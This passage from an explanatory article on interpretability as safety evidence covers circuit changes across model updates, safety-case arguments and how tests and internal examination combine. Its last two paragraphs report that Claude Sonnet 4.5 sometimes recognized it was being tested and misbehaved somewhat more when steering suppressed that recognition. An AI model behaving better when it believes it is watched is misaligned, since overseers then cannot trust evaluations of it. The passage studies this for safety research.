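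The two versions shared between 0.8% and 29% of their combined connections. The overlap was lowest on a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. On this task, the influential connections also moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5 in both model families. On the task of choosing between names, the overlap was 9% to 19%, and the connections stayed at roughly the same depth.

A low overlap alone does not show that the mechanism changed, because circuits for the same task in a single model can also share few connections. The large change in depth is stronger evidence, and it persisted when Kong and colleagues resampled the prompts. Both versions of the model had answered these examples correctly, so a developer who looked only at the outputs would have seen no sign that an explanation of the original model might no longer apply.

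Ordinary updates probably change a model much less than this, and some mechanisms may carry over. But someone would have to check whether an explanation still applied after each update. The limit from plain testing also stops applying when the model changes, but the bank can run another 3,000 tests automatically. Rebuilding an explanation by hand could take much longer.

### Explanations as one source of evidence

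Developers can use explanations without relying on them alone to establish a bound. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a framework that combines several kinds of argument to justify deploying an AI system. A developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Evidence about a model's internals is most relevant to whether the system can be trusted.

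How much an explanation adds depends on whether it catches problems that tests miss. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, tests would detect the flaw half the time, and sound models always pass. If the model passes, the chance of a flaw falls to 5.3%. If an examination of its internals would also detect half of all flaws, independently of the tests, passing both lowers the chance to 2.7%. If the examination misses exactly the same flaws as the tests, the chance stays at 5.3%.

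Nanda therefore values interpretability as a signal whose errors may differ from those of other methods. Olah warns that using AI systems to interpret other AI systems could make these errors more alike. Both sets of figures also depend on detection rates that developers can estimate only for flaws they already know how to create or recognize. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

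Anthropic combined the two kinds of evidence when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model sometimes recognized that it was being tested, so its good behavior might not have carried over to real use. Researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognizing a test and ran the tests again. A simple method of steering the activity worked better than more complex ones. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk about Google DeepMind's change of direction, cites this work as an influential example.

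The model misbehaved somewhat more often when steering suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look slightly safer than it was. This would have been hard to discover through testing alone. But the steering may not have suppressed that recognition completely, and the results still came from a limited set of situations that Anthropic had chosen.
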